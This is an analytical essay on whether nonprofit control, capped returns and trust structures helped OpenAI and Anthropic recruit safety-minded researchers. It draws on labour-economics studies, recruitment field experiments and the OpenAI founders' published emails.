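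Glaeser and Shleifer remarked, without modeling it, that nonprofit status could signal altruism because founders who care about quality lose less by adopting it, which meets Spence's condition for a signal. The signal would matter most where people could not otherwise recognize a founder's motives. They supposed that Mother Teresa could have convinced everyone of her commitment even while running a for-profit. AI safety was a small field when both companies began, and a recruit who had worked with the founders may have learned more about their motives from that than from any charter.

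Removing the profit motive does not ensure that directors will pursue the mission, either. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, pointed out that nonprofits face no equivalent of powerful shareholders or takeover threats, and that their boards rarely answer to anyone outside the organization. A recruit might reasonably put q at 0.7 under nonprofit control, but not at 1.

### Why staff hold back when an owner can take the gain

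Who owns the profit may also affect how hard people work once they have joined. Francois, in *Not-for-profit Provision of Public Services*, considered employees who would do more than their job requires if the extra work improved the service. Suppose everyone on a safety team of ten works 10% longer without pay. An owner could dismiss one of them and still get almost as much testing as before, so the extra hours would raise profits instead of safety. Staff who expected this would not work those hours. They would have more reason to work them if nobody in charge could keep the money saved. A nonprofit's directors could still spend that money on a larger training run, so this works only if the directors want the testing too.

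*Thanks for nothing?* (Ghatak and Mueller, 2010) builds on a related mechanism from Francois's work, in which a manager can rescue a project that a worker has neglected. Suppose success brings $1.5 million in profit, the manager values the mission at a further $400,000, and a rescue costs $1.6 million. A manager who owns the firm gains $1.9 million from success and would step in. The worker knows this, so caring about the project gives them no reason to work hard, and the owner has to pay them more to do so. If the manager can enjoy only half the profit, success is worth $1.15 million to them, which is less than the cost of a rescue. The project then depends on the worker, who will work hard for less pay because they care about it.

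Ghatak and Mueller were critical of this bargain because the nonprofit saves money by shifting a burden onto its staff. In their model, it can do so only while motivated workers are plentiful. When employers have to compete for these workers, for-profit firms drive nonprofits out. Skilled safety-minded researchers are scarce, so this is a serious objection to the claim that nonprofit status helps an AI company hire them. But the model leaves out any conflict between profit and quality, which is what those researchers worry about most.

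*How important is pro-social behaviour in the delivery of public services?* (2011) reports that nonprofit staff were significantly more likely to do unpaid overtime than staff at for-profit firms, but that people who moved between the two sectors did not change how much they did. If the nonprofit form itself had motivated them, the amount should have changed when they moved. Nonprofits seem instead to attract people who would do unpaid overtime anywhere, which suggests that the form affects who joins more than how hard they work.

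Some researchers may care only about the outcome, not about contributing to it themselves, so they would take a job only if the next candidate would do it worse. *Making a Difference* (Francois, 2007) compares this to choosing a university department head. Most professors would rather leave the post to a colleague, but some volunteer when a self-interested candidate might get it. They would have no reason to volunteer if a contract or close supervision ensured that any head would do the job properly. Similarly, a structure that guaranteed careful conduct whoever worked there would remove one motive for joining, so a stronger guarantee might not attract everyone who cares about safety.

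### What changes if the company can remove the constraint

Nonprofit status commits a founder to very little if the founder can later convert the organization and keep the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made the commitment fairly credible because it restricts what a converted nonprofit can do with its profits, though many hospitals had converted when managed care reduced their revenue.

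Timing matters because the restriction costs little while a company is young. Suppose it costs an insincere employer $10 million a year for the first four years, mostly through worse terms from investors, and $100 million a year after that, when the company could be making large profits. While the restriction lasts, it has a 70% chance of forcing even this employer to keep the mission, so recruits together accept $32 million a year less in pay. The ten-year totals are as follows.

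| | Permanent | Removed after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on pay | $320 million | $128 million |
| Cost to an insincere employer | $640 million | $40 million |
| Net result | −$320 million | +$88 million |

The insincere employer would reject the permanent restriction and copy the removable one. A sincere employer that would have refused most of the later profits anyway might lose only $10 million a year, or $100 million over the decade, so it could afford the permanent restriction. Copying the removable restriction would stop being profitable for the insincere employer if removing it later cost more than $88 million in legal fees, payments to a charity and staff departures.

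Recruits may expect the employer to remove the restriction after four years. If a serious test of the mission is equally likely in each of the ten years, q is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.46. The saving falls to $64,000 per person, or $12.8 million a year, and the insincere employer still comes out about $11 million ahead. A sincere employer that plans to keep the restriction forever gets the same small discount each year, unless it can show that removal would be difficult.

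A permanent commitment to a mission can also lead to bad decisions. In a chapter of Powell and Bromley's *The Nonprofit Sector* (2020), Maitreesh Ghatak compared rigid organizations with "social enterprises", whose managers choose between profit and purpose case by case. A nonprofit always favors the purpose, even when a small social gain costs a great deal of money. Flexible managers can do better if they care about the purpose, but outsiders see only their choices, not the facts that justified them. If an AI company releases a model early, for example, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it had good evidence that the model was safe or just needed the revenue.

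A plain PBC leaves this kind of discretion to its directors, so recruits have to judge those directors or, at Anthropic, the trustees who choose most of them. OpenAI's original structure put tighter limits on the money.

| Structure | Cost to a founder who wants profit | What recruits can see | What it takes to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control with capped returns (OpenAI, 2019–2025) | Everything above the cap, and a board bound to the mission | The published charter and the agreements staff sign | A restructuring that attorneys general can contest |
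| Plain PBC | Little, since only stockholders can sue over the balance | The legal form and the stated benefit | A stockholder vote |
| PBC with a trust (Anthropic) | The choice of most directors, but no limit on returns | The trustees and the directors they elect, but not the trust agreement | A large supermajority of stockholders |

By Spence's test, nonprofit control was the strongest signal of the three. It was also hard for OpenAI to abandon, given the concessions that the attorneys general obtained in 2025. Even so, someone who joined in 2019 because of the cap on returns saw it removed within seven years. OpenAI's present structure has no cap but leaves the Foundation in control, so it would still constrain a profit-seeking founder more than a plain PBC would.

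The trust is harder to assess as a sign of the founders' commitment. Anthropic's founders and staff keep the full value of their shares, so a profit-seeking founder gives up little under the trust unless the trustees elect directors willing to hold the company back. Recruits can't easily judge in advance whether they will. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together could overrule the trust, it is also easier to undo than it looks, though a recruit who trusted the staff more than the trustees might not mind that.

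### Low pay and interviews as ways to test recruits

An employer can also screen recruits for motivation, for example by offering low pay. *The Moral High Ground* (2007), a study of Canadian nonprofit directors, cites Handy and Katz's 1998 argument that lower pay can lead the more committed managers to select themselves. In their model, the employer can test ability but not motivation, so it commits to a wage that only motivated people would accept.

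Delfgaauw and Dur (2005), in *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation*, objected that the most motivated person may never see the vacancy. For example, imagine that Ana, Ben and Carla would give up $200,000, $100,000 and $50,000 of a $500,000 salary for the mission, and that each has an even chance of noticing the advertisement. Only Ana would accept $300,000, so the job would be filled half the time. At $400,000 Ben would accept too, and the chance would rise to 75%. At $450,000 all three would accept and the chance would be 87.5%, but the company might hire Carla, the least motivated. An AI company that needs a rare skill quickly may not be able to wait for the most motivated candidate.

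Applying also takes time and effort. In the 2003 version of the paper, Delfgaauw and Dur showed that this can leave an employer with no candidates. If the employer can see how motivated applicants are, it will offer each the least they would accept, which doesn't make up for the effort of applying. If it can't, the least motivated potential applicant expects the offer to be too low to justify that effort and doesn't apply. The next least motivated is then in the same position, and so on until nobody applies. Promising a minimum salary solves this problem, but promising a maximum, which is Handy and Katz's device, does not help.

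An employer can instead ask about values in interviews, as Anthropic does. In Delfgaauw and Dur's model, applicants hide their enthusiasm from an employer with strong bargaining power, because admitting it would lower the offer. Guaranteeing a minimum offer gives them a reason to be open. At a company with high pay and valuable stock, candidates seem more likely to exaggerate their commitment, and an interviewer may struggle to tell a rehearsed answer from a sincere one.

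Low pay does not signal that an employer will keep to its mission, because a careless company saves as much from low salaries as a careful one. A restriction on profit can both inform recruits about the employer and put off people who want unlimited returns. Non (2011) found that a single employment contract can likewise show an employer's goodwill and select workers who respond to that goodwill. In his model, this contract offers strong incentives and relatively high expected pay, so an employer can screen workers without paying badly.

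### If few recruits read the charter

All of this assumes that recruits know what the structure does. Most people don't read a company's charter before taking a job there, and a researcher with several offers may spend more time on the stock grant. If only ten of the 200 hires understood the structure, the employer would save $1.6 million a year instead of $32 million, which would hardly justify restructuring the company.

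But recruits can rely on someone else's reading. *Signaling to Experts*, by Kurlat and Scheuer, extends Spence's model to employers who differ in how well they can assess workers directly. Recruits also differ in how well they can assess a company, since a few can follow a stockholder agreement and others know people inside. If half of the remaining 190 hires heard a reliable account from the ten who understood it, the saving would be $16.8 million a year. Expert readers also make copying riskier, because if one of them finds a flaw, the company can lose its discount with everyone who hears about it.

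News of this sort could travel quickly among safety-minded researchers, many of whom know one another or read the same forums. Outsiders have analyzed Anthropic's trust on LessWrong, for example, although some of their posts came after Anthropic had hired many of its staff. While the trust agreement remained private, even the most diligent experts had to estimate its strength from Anthropic's own descriptions, so recruits still relied partly on the company's word.

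## Do workers in other fields trade pay for mission?

Biologists who finish their postdoctoral training often get several job offers at once. Some employers let their scientists pursue and publish research much as a university would. Among the offers each biologist receives, those with more of this freedom tend to pay less. This also holds among nonacademic jobs alone, so it does not simply reflect the gap between university and industry salaries.

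Measuring the discount requires comparing offers made to the same person. Suppose a strong biologist has two offers of $110,000 from firms that allow publishing and one of $120,000 from a firm that does not. A weaker biologist has one offer of $80,000 that allows publishing and two of $90,000 that do not. Each must give up $10,000 a year to publish. But the stronger biologist gets more of the offers that allow publishing, so both kinds of job pay $100,000 on average, and a simple comparison of salaries would show no discount.

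These biologists resemble AI researchers more closely than most workers in this literature do, since they have long scientific training and employers compete for them. But freedom to publish benefits the scientist personally. Papers build a reputation that can lead to a better job, so accepting lower pay for that freedom may be partly an investment. OpenAI's early recruits could expect to publish as well as to work under a charity, which makes it harder to tell how much the charitable structure attracted them.

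### The nonprofit pay gap

Comparisons of nonprofit and for-profit pay bear more directly on legal structure, although they usually involve different people in different jobs. *The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World* (Preston, 1989) used two national surveys of American white-collar workers and found that managers and professionals earned about 18% less at nonprofits, and clerical and sales workers about 5% less. Preston theorized that people accept lower wages for the chance to produce something that benefits others, but she wanted more research before treating the gap as proof.

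The gap disappeared in a much larger sample. Leete (2001), in *Whither the Nonprofit Wage Differential?*, analyzed 4.1 million private-sector employees from the 1990 census. After standard adjustments for workers' characteristics, nonprofit staff overall earned the same as for-profit staff or slightly more. But Leete found significant gaps within particular industries and occupations, which an economy-wide average can hide. For example, if lawyers earned less at nonprofits and childcare workers earned more, the two gaps could cancel out.

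The nonprofit and for-profit workforces also differ greatly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American nonprofit workers are more educated, more likely to be women and more likely to have professional jobs, often in hospitals, schools and social services. Researchers can adjust for education and occupation, but not easily for ambition or skill that employers notice but surveys don't measure.

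*Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (2020) used American tax records to follow people who changed jobs. The average nonprofit worker earned 5.5% less than the average for-profit worker, but 80% of that gap came from differences between the workers themselves, and only 20% came from working at a nonprofit. The same person would therefore earn about 1.1% less at a nonprofit, or $5,500 less on a salary of $500,000.

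Nonprofit workers give up very little pay for their mission, but this does not show that they care little about it. The pay gap depends on the last workers hired, and American nonprofits employ so many people that those workers would probably be just as happy elsewhere.

The pay gap may also depend on skill. DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2016) compared employers in California and found that nonprofits paid lower wages, with a wider gap in jobs that required more skill. Preston's figures for professionals and clerks show the same pattern. The Californian nonprofits also offered more training and benefits, which offset part of the lower pay. They used less incentive pay, as Besley and Ghatak's model predicts for employers whose staff share the mission, but this may be simply because nonprofits have no shares to give out.

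### What a message about the employer is worth

An employer's legal form is hard to separate from its industry, colleagues and reputation. An experiment can separate them by giving some workers an extra piece of information about an employer and keeping everything else the same. For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) recruited people for short jobs in two online marketplaces. A randomly chosen group received a message about the employer's social responsibility, and then everyone stated the pay they would accept.

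In the first experiment, the message lowered the average worker's pay demands only marginally. It had a significant effect on the best performers, who would normally have asked for more than everyone else but gave up that premium. In the second, workers who had read about the employer's social responsibility bid 44% less for the same job.

The result for the best performers is encouraging for a mission-led employer, because low pay would otherwise drive them away first. But only one of the two experiments is known to have found this pattern, and top performers on a freelance website are not choosing between careers.

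Workers may also have bid lower out of self-interest rather than concern for the cause. Columbia Business School, where Burbano teaches, explained that workers trust responsible firms more and expect better treatment from them. Burbano concluded that even purely self-interested people prefer such employers. That makes sense for a freelancer who has never met the client and may worry about getting paid. Such trust probably matters less to a researcher with a signed contract at a well-known laboratory, although they might still wonder how the company would treat staff who raised safety concerns.

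Another possible reason comes from *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, in which Burbano found that information about an employer's charitable giving made gig workers feel closer to the employer, especially those who had felt distant from it. AI researchers see their colleagues every day, so they would feel less distant to begin with.

### Does high pay put off motivated applicants?

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with very rich companies for staff, so they have reason to pay well. If high pay deterred people who cared about the mission, it would counteract a corporate structure meant to attract them. Three large experiments have tested whether high pay has this effect in recruiting public health and community workers, and their results differ.

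#### Uganda: the advertised pay changed what people thought the job was

For *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), Deserranno worked with BRAC, a large development charity that was recruiting women in rural Uganda as part-time health promoters. A promoter visits households, gives health advice and checks on pregnant women and new mothers. BRAC pays her no salary, but she earns a small margin selling soap, salt, oil and similar goods, so the job is partly social service and partly small business.

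The terms of the job were the same in every village, but promoters' earnings varied so much that BRAC could truthfully advertise very different figures. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, the leaflets advertised monthly earnings of up to 200,000 shillings (about $59) in some villages, up to 30,000 (about $9) in others, and at least 7,000 (about $2) in the rest.

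Deserranno ran two experiments. In 231 communities, 6,844 people read a leaflet and answered questions about the job. In another 315 communities, nearly 4,900 women read the leaflet and could apply. Nobody asked this second group beforehand what they thought of the job, because the questions might have affected whether they applied.

Among people who saw the lowest pay figure, about 40% thought promoters did the job mainly for private reasons such as earning money. The highest figure raised that share by 6.9 percentage points. It also raised the average number of applicants per vacancy from two to three. Compared with the lowest figure, it made women who had never volunteered in health care three times as likely to apply, but made women who had volunteered 36% less likely to.

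The difference persisted among the 301 women BRAC chose. Deserranno invited them to donate privately to a public health charity, and those recruited with the highest figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the lowest. They also did worse at the job, making fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers. After two years they were 14 percentage points more likely to have quit.

Some women may have quit out of disappointment rather than low social motivation, since those who had read the figure of 200,000 shillings earned the same as everyone else. Adjusting for social motivation reduced the gap in quitting by 40%, so disappointment could explain much of the rest. It can't explain the effect on applications, because the women applied before they had earned anything. Deserranno's published article, *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), reports the same main findings. J-PAL notes that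 BRAC now describes the role more as volunteering and says less about the money.

#### Mexico: a higher salary attracted abler people who were no less motivated

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a drive by Mexico's federal government to recruit 350 agents who would identify what was lacking in 167 of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. Each of the 106 recruitment sites advertised a monthly salary of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos, assigned at random. More than 2,200 people took an exam that measured intelligence, personality and motivation.

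Applicants at the higher-paying sites scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on the intelligence test and had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs. They also scored roughly an eighth of a standard deviation higher on an index of public service motivation. The higher salary also helped fill posts, as 58% of the people the government selected took the job at that salary, compared with 43% at the lower one.

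Pay mattered most for the least attractive posts. Among candidates the government managed to contact, about 80% accepted a job less than 100 kilometers from home at either salary. When the job was more than 200 kilometers away, acceptance stayed near 80% at the higher salary but fell to 25% at the lower one. The extra third in pay acted as a compensating wage differential, making up for the distance.

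In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, higher pay can attract people who are both more able and more committed. Suppose Luis could earn 4,000 pesos a month elsewhere and values public service at 500, while Elena could earn 5,800 and values it at 1,000. At a salary of 3,750, the job is worth 4,250 to Luis, who applies, and 4,750 to Elena, who does not. At 5,000, it is worth 6,000 to Elena, so she applies too. Elena needs a higher salary than Luis because she could earn 1,800 more elsewhere but values public service at only 500 more. If ability and commitment were unrelated in the population, the model predicts that higher pay would reduce applicants' average commitment.

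The evidence on motivation is weaker than the evidence on ability. It comes mostly from a questionnaire that people filled in while applying for a job, although they signed an honor code and the researchers saw no sign of slanted answers. Applicants' reports of their past behavior were mixed. Those at the higher-paying sites were about as likely to have volunteered in the past year but 9.6 percentage points less likely to have done charity work. They also gave slightly more to a shared pot in a hypothetical game.

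#### Zambia: career prospects attracted better health workers

Zambia's government faced a similar choice in 2010, when it created a civil-service post for community health workers and planned to place two in each of 167 communities. The ministry's head of human resources worried that recruits who saw themselves as civil servants might not "be connected to the community."

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 48 districts to one of two recruitment posters. One emphasized serving the community, while the other emphasized career prospects and named more senior jobs that could follow, such as nurse and clinical officer. Neither mentioned pay, so this experiment tested a different kind of personal benefit from the experiments in Uganda and Mexico.

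The career poster attracted applicants with better school exam results than the community poster did. A quarter of them hoped for a higher-ranked job in the ministry, compared with 19% of the community poster's applicants. They were slightly less concerned with other people's welfare on average, though that difference could easily have been chance. Among the three best-qualified applicants for each health post, there was no such difference in concern for others.

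Ashraf and colleagues attribute this to outside offers. A well-qualified person usually has better alternatives, so one who applies for a village health job probably cares a good deal about the village. A less qualified person may apply only because it is the best job available. The local hiring panels gave much more weight to qualifications than to prosociality, so they hired mostly from the well-qualified applicants, among whom the two posters had made no difference to motivation.

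Everyone hired then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects. To check whether their expectations had become similar, the researchers asked each recruit, on arrival and again after training, to divide 50 beans among cards that named possible benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 38% more weight on career prospects than the others did. After training, the two groups gave similar answers. Any later difference in their work should therefore have come from who they were rather than what they expected to gain.

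The recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of children under five who were underweight was 25% lower in the places they served. By 2019, only five of the 307 health workers in the two groups had applied for the training required for promotion.

#### Why the results differ

| | Uganda | Mexico | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
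| Employer | Charity | Federal government | Health ministry |
| What varied | Advertised earnings, from about $2 to $59 a month | Salary of 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month | Emphasis on career or community |
| Motivation of applicants | Lower with high pay | Slightly higher on a questionnaire, mixed on past behavior | No difference among the best qualified |
| Work after hiring | Worse with high pay | Not part of the results | Better with the career poster |

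Deserranno attributes the Ugandan result to the job being unfamiliar, which led candidates to use the pay to guess what the work would be like. For a familiar job, she argues, higher pay attracts people who want money without putting off people who want to help. But the Mexican and Zambian posts were also new, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

The sales work probably explains the difference. A woman who read that a health promoter could earn 200,000 shillings had good reason to suspect that she would spend her time selling soap, because the money came from sales. Applicants could not infer this from a government salary. The range of pay was also far wider in Uganda, where the top figure was nearly 29 times the bottom one, than in Mexico, where it was a third higher.

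The experiments also drew on different groups of people. BRAC recruited only from its village microfinance groups, and its applicants had similar education and income whichever pay figure it advertised. Deserranno suggests that people in these groups may have been too similar for higher pay to attract more able applicants. The Mexican and Zambian employers had applicants with a wider range of ability, and the Zambian selection panels favored the more able ones. BRAC had only two or three applicants per vacancy, so it had little chance to offset a change in who applied by choosing among them.

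Finally, part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Deserranno measured past volunteering and real donations. The Mexican result looks less favorable on past charity work, the item most like these, than on the questionnaire. If Dal Bó and colleagues had been able to observe donations, the two experiments' results might have been more similar.

A later experiment with agricultural extension workers in Sierra Leone suggests that recruitment messages may not be very dependable. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues found that financial incentives and community monitoring both improved services, but attempts to improve recruitment did not. They also found that the financial incentives did little to displace workers' existing motivation.

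### What carries over to AI researchers

The BRAC job resembles one at OpenAI or Anthropic in that both combine a social purpose with selling a product, and an outsider can't easily tell which will come first. A very high salary could therefore make a safety-minded researcher suspect that the product comes first. But AI researchers have much better information than the Ugandan candidates had. They can read a laboratory's research and ask people who work there. They can also see that the other leading laboratories pay well, so a high salary is little help in telling them apart.

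The Zambian result is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the outside offers being better. A talented person shows some commitment by turning down a better-paid job for a village health post, but not by joining an AI laboratory that matches the best offer elsewhere.

Percentages from such small sums are also hard to apply to large salaries. A freelancer who bids 44% less for a $20 task gives up $8.80, while a researcher who took the same cut from a $500,000 salary would give up $220,000 every year. But the researcher could live comfortably on the remaining $280,000, while a Ugandan promoter had far less to live on. It is unclear which of them would find it easier to give up pay for the mission.

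Most of these studies also varied a message, a wage or the wording of a poster, not who controlled the employer. The nonprofit pay studies compare legal forms, but a nurse at a nonprofit hospital may care about patients without thinking about the hospital's board. The pay penalty of about 1% for people who changed jobs gives little reason to expect nonprofit status alone to save an AI company much money.

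The workers in Burbano's study responded to a message even though no restriction on profit backed it up. An AI company might likewise attract some researchers just by stating its mission, in which case a binding structure would add little. But a freelancer has hardly any reason to check a client's claims before a job that may last an afternoon. A researcher who is choosing where to spend several years, and who worries about what the company will do with the results, has much more reason to ask what would stop it from abandoning its mission.

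## How did OpenAI use its nonprofit control to recruit?

OpenAI's founders discussed how to attract researchers before they agreed on a name or legal form. Much of their correspondence became public after Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued Sam Altman and the company in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails online. They are unusually good evidence because the founders wrote them while making their first offers.

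### The first offers

In his May 2015 email, Altman had mentioned both a nonprofit and startup-like pay. A month later he suggested to Musk a way to combine them. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and a group of five would decide what that meant in unclear cases. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers would get a competitive salary and stock in Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman then ran. The stock could make them rich, but their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build", which Altman thought would remove some of the conflict of interest.

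OpenAI's first pay package included Y Combinator stock, which would not lose value if OpenAI delayed a profitable release, so the package itself gave the mission some protection. That protection weakened in 2019, when OpenAI began giving staff stakes in its own business.

Altman also told Musk in November 2015 that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Recruits would have learned from such a contract that the board could block a dangerous release. It is unclear whether the contracts people signed mentioned the rule.

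Musk replied that combining Y Combinator stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives", and that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

Two days later Greg Brockman, another co-founder, showed Musk the first offer, a salary of $175,000 and 0.25% of each batch of Y Combinator startups during the researcher's time at OpenAI. In his covering email to candidates, Brockman listed health insurance, parental leave, visa help and paid travel to conferences, but did not mention the nonprofit or its board. Candidates at this stage had presumably already heard the case for joining, so the omission is weak evidence that the structure didn't matter.

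OpenAI's founders presented its nonprofit structure as a reason to join in their drafts of the public announcement. Brockman wanted wording that would appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire", and hoped to shift the field's conversation toward "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". On December 8, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In his draft of the opening, Musk described OpenAI as a nonprofit with no obligation to generate financial returns. He conceded that others would pay more, "but we believe the goal and the structure are right", and hoped this would matter most to the best people in the field. Altman rewrote the middle of the draft about an hour later and kept those sentences.

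This document links structure to recruiting more directly than any other from OpenAI's early years. The founders intended to ask researchers to accept less money in return for a goal and a structure, as the theory of compensating wage differentials predicts. But they offered the goal and the structure together, so a researcher who accepted might have cared only about the goal. Musk's praise for the structure is also hard to take at face value, since he had told Altman 18 days earlier that it did not seem optimal.

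The founders soon backed the argument with higher pay. On the morning of the launch, December 11, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. He thought the recruits were all motivated by the mission, but he proposed raising their pay as "a good signal" that OpenAI would take care of them. About an hour later he told Musk that everyone felt great and that people were saying DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised everyone's salary and asked each recruit to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

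The recruits' reaction is some of the earliest evidence that the mission mattered to them, and it apparently came before the raise. But Musk heard about it from Altman, who had good reason to reassure a donor. "Do the right thing" also describes a purpose, and people could have felt the same about an investor-owned company.

A later exchange suggests that the founders were not trying to select for people willing to accept less pay. In February 2016 Brockman was negotiating with a candidate who worried about a large pay cut. Brockman asked Musk whether OpenAI should stick to its offer and tell the candidate to join only if he was excited enough to accept the cut. Musk told him to offer more and do "whatever it takes" to get the best people. Musk was worried about losing to DeepMind, and turning away strong researchers who wanted more money would have made that more likely.

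The founders were also part of the attraction, since researchers who joined the charity in 2015 gained a famous backer and some of the strongest colleagues in the field. Altman told Musk in June 2015 that even his public support would help with recruiting, and Musk later offered to telephone anyone who was undecided. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026), Brockman admitted hoping that an introduction to Musk would persuade the potential founding team to join. Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to become OpenAI's leading scientist, emailed Musk and Altman in September 2017 on behalf of himself and Brockman. He attributed the nonprofit's success to both men's involvement, with Altman as a counterbalance to Musk (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

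### Openness was a separate attraction

OpenAI's name suggested that it would share its research, which many researchers wanted to do. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that this policy was dangerous and might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever partly agreed. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the technology, and that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, when it would be "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed.

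Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason for a policy that appealed to researchers, and he expected the policy to be temporary. Someone who joined to work openly might reasonably have felt misled on reading that email. But the founders did not entirely hide that the policy might change. In draft answers to a *Wired* fact checker in March 2016, Brockman explained that giving away research might not be the best approach in the longer term, though he did not mention recruiting.

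The email is not evidence that OpenAI became a nonprofit in order to recruit, because a company can publish its research without being a charity. Google submitted 83 papers to a leading machine learning conference in 2018, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT each submitted 20 to 30. A charity can also publish little, and in January 2018, when OpenAI had no for-profit arm, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to write papers.

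A researcher who mainly wanted to publish could therefore have done so at Google, and had less reason to choose OpenAI as time went on. But Google, unlike OpenAI at its founding, had shareholders. OpenAI's first recruits got both openness and a charity as their employer, so their decision to join doesn't show which they valued. Similarly, biologists who accept less pay for the freedom to publish may care little about who owns the laboratory.

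### From a charity to a signed agreement

By the summer of 2017, the founders were planning to change the structure they had promoted. In July, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should remain a research nonprofit until the end of the year and add a for-profit starting in 2018. After Musk sued, OpenAI published a timeline that dated the founders' agreement on a for-profit to that summer. The talks broke down in September because Musk wanted majority ownership and control. Within days, the leaders told almost all the staff that the for-profit was not happening.

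Brockman and Sutskever had kept the whole team informed during the talks, which bothered Altman because he felt it distracted the team. It is not known whether the two men also told candidates. Anyone considering an offer that summer because OpenAI was a charity would have wanted to know that its leaders expected this to change within six months.

After the talks failed, Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". To keep it, he argued, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its "fiduciary duty should be to humanity". He also wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety and give governments unbiased advice. The same email included a plan to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, so he probably saw recruiting as one use for the moral high ground, though he did not say so directly.

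Brockman added that OpenAI was losing people over pay, "but pretty much only on comp". If he was right, candidates had few other objections, which would fit with the mission appealing to them. But he was defending his record to a donor who had just said OpenAI was on a path of certain failure. He also could not easily know whether the people who declined would have joined for equal pay.

OpenAI's leaders did believe that safety staff cared about how the organization raised money. In the same month, Altman was considering an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. He told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about its possible effects, and that it was "really important we get buy-in" from the whole team. OpenAI dropped the idea, but Musk had also refused to support it, so the staff's concerns may not have been decisive.

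OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 and presented it as a strategy refined over two years with comments from people inside and outside the organization. Although the Charter was, on its own, only a statement of policy, it gave recruiters a short public document to point to, with specific promises about safety and about helping a rival that was close to success.

In March 2019 OpenAI made the Charter part of its agreements with staff. Altman emailed Musk a draft announcement of the capped-profit company. In it, he wrote that paperwork for employees and investors began with a notice that the mission came before their returns. He ended by saying that OpenAI had designed its structure to help it affect the world positively, and that it was hiring.

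Recruits in 2019 therefore heard two arguments. The new company could give them equity like a startup's, which the charity could not, and nonprofit control was supposed to keep financial interests from overriding the mission. The agreement made the second argument more believable than a mission statement would have, because it was a legal document in which OpenAI told people they might lose their money.

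The document employees signed protected OpenAI more clearly than it protected the mission. If the board gave up profits for safety, OpenAI could show a disappointed employee what they had signed. An employee who thought the board was neglecting safety would have found it harder to use the document against OpenAI, since it mainly contained the employee's own promise to accept losses.

### What former employees wrote about recruiting

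The fullest account of how OpenAI recruited after 2019 comes from former employees. In April 2025, twelve of them asked the court in Musk's case to accept an amicus brief, a document that people outside a lawsuit submit to help the court. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented them. The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, and included Todor Markov, a researcher, and Rosie Campbell, who had worked on preparing for AGI. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that most had held jobs in AI safety or policy.

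The twelve opposed OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Their passage on recruiting is the most specific public statement on the subject. All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition* quoted their statement that people recruiting for OpenAI commonly cited its "unique governance structure" to candidates as a difference from rivals such as Google and Anthropic and an important reason to join. The former employees also said OpenAI assured potential hires that nonprofit control was critical to its mission.

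The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reported the same allegation and added that recruiters used the structure particularly to attract people who worried about AI safety. Some of these people reportedly turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would ensure ethical development.

Anthropic was founded in 2021, so recruiters must have been comparing the two when OpenAI already had its capped-profit company and, for most of the period, a close commercial relationship with Microsoft. They could still present OpenAI's structure as the stricter one because Anthropic was a public benefit corporation with no limit on investors' returns, and it did not name the first trustees of its trust until 2023.

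The former employees also recalled hearing about the structure after they were hired. They said that at a staff meeting in late 2020, Altman called the nonprofit's governance and oversight "paramount" in putting safety and broad benefits ahead of short-term financial gains. He made a similar point publicly in written testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, saying that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Candidates who checked a recruiter's claims would have found the chief executive agreeing with them in public.

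The twelve cited the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival to show why nonprofit control mattered. They argued that shareholders in control would have an incentive to do the opposite, and might cut corners on safety to catch up. A researcher who took the promise seriously therefore had a reason to care about OpenAI's legal form as well as its stated aims. NBC San Diego quoted the brief's conclusion that giving up nonprofit control would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments.

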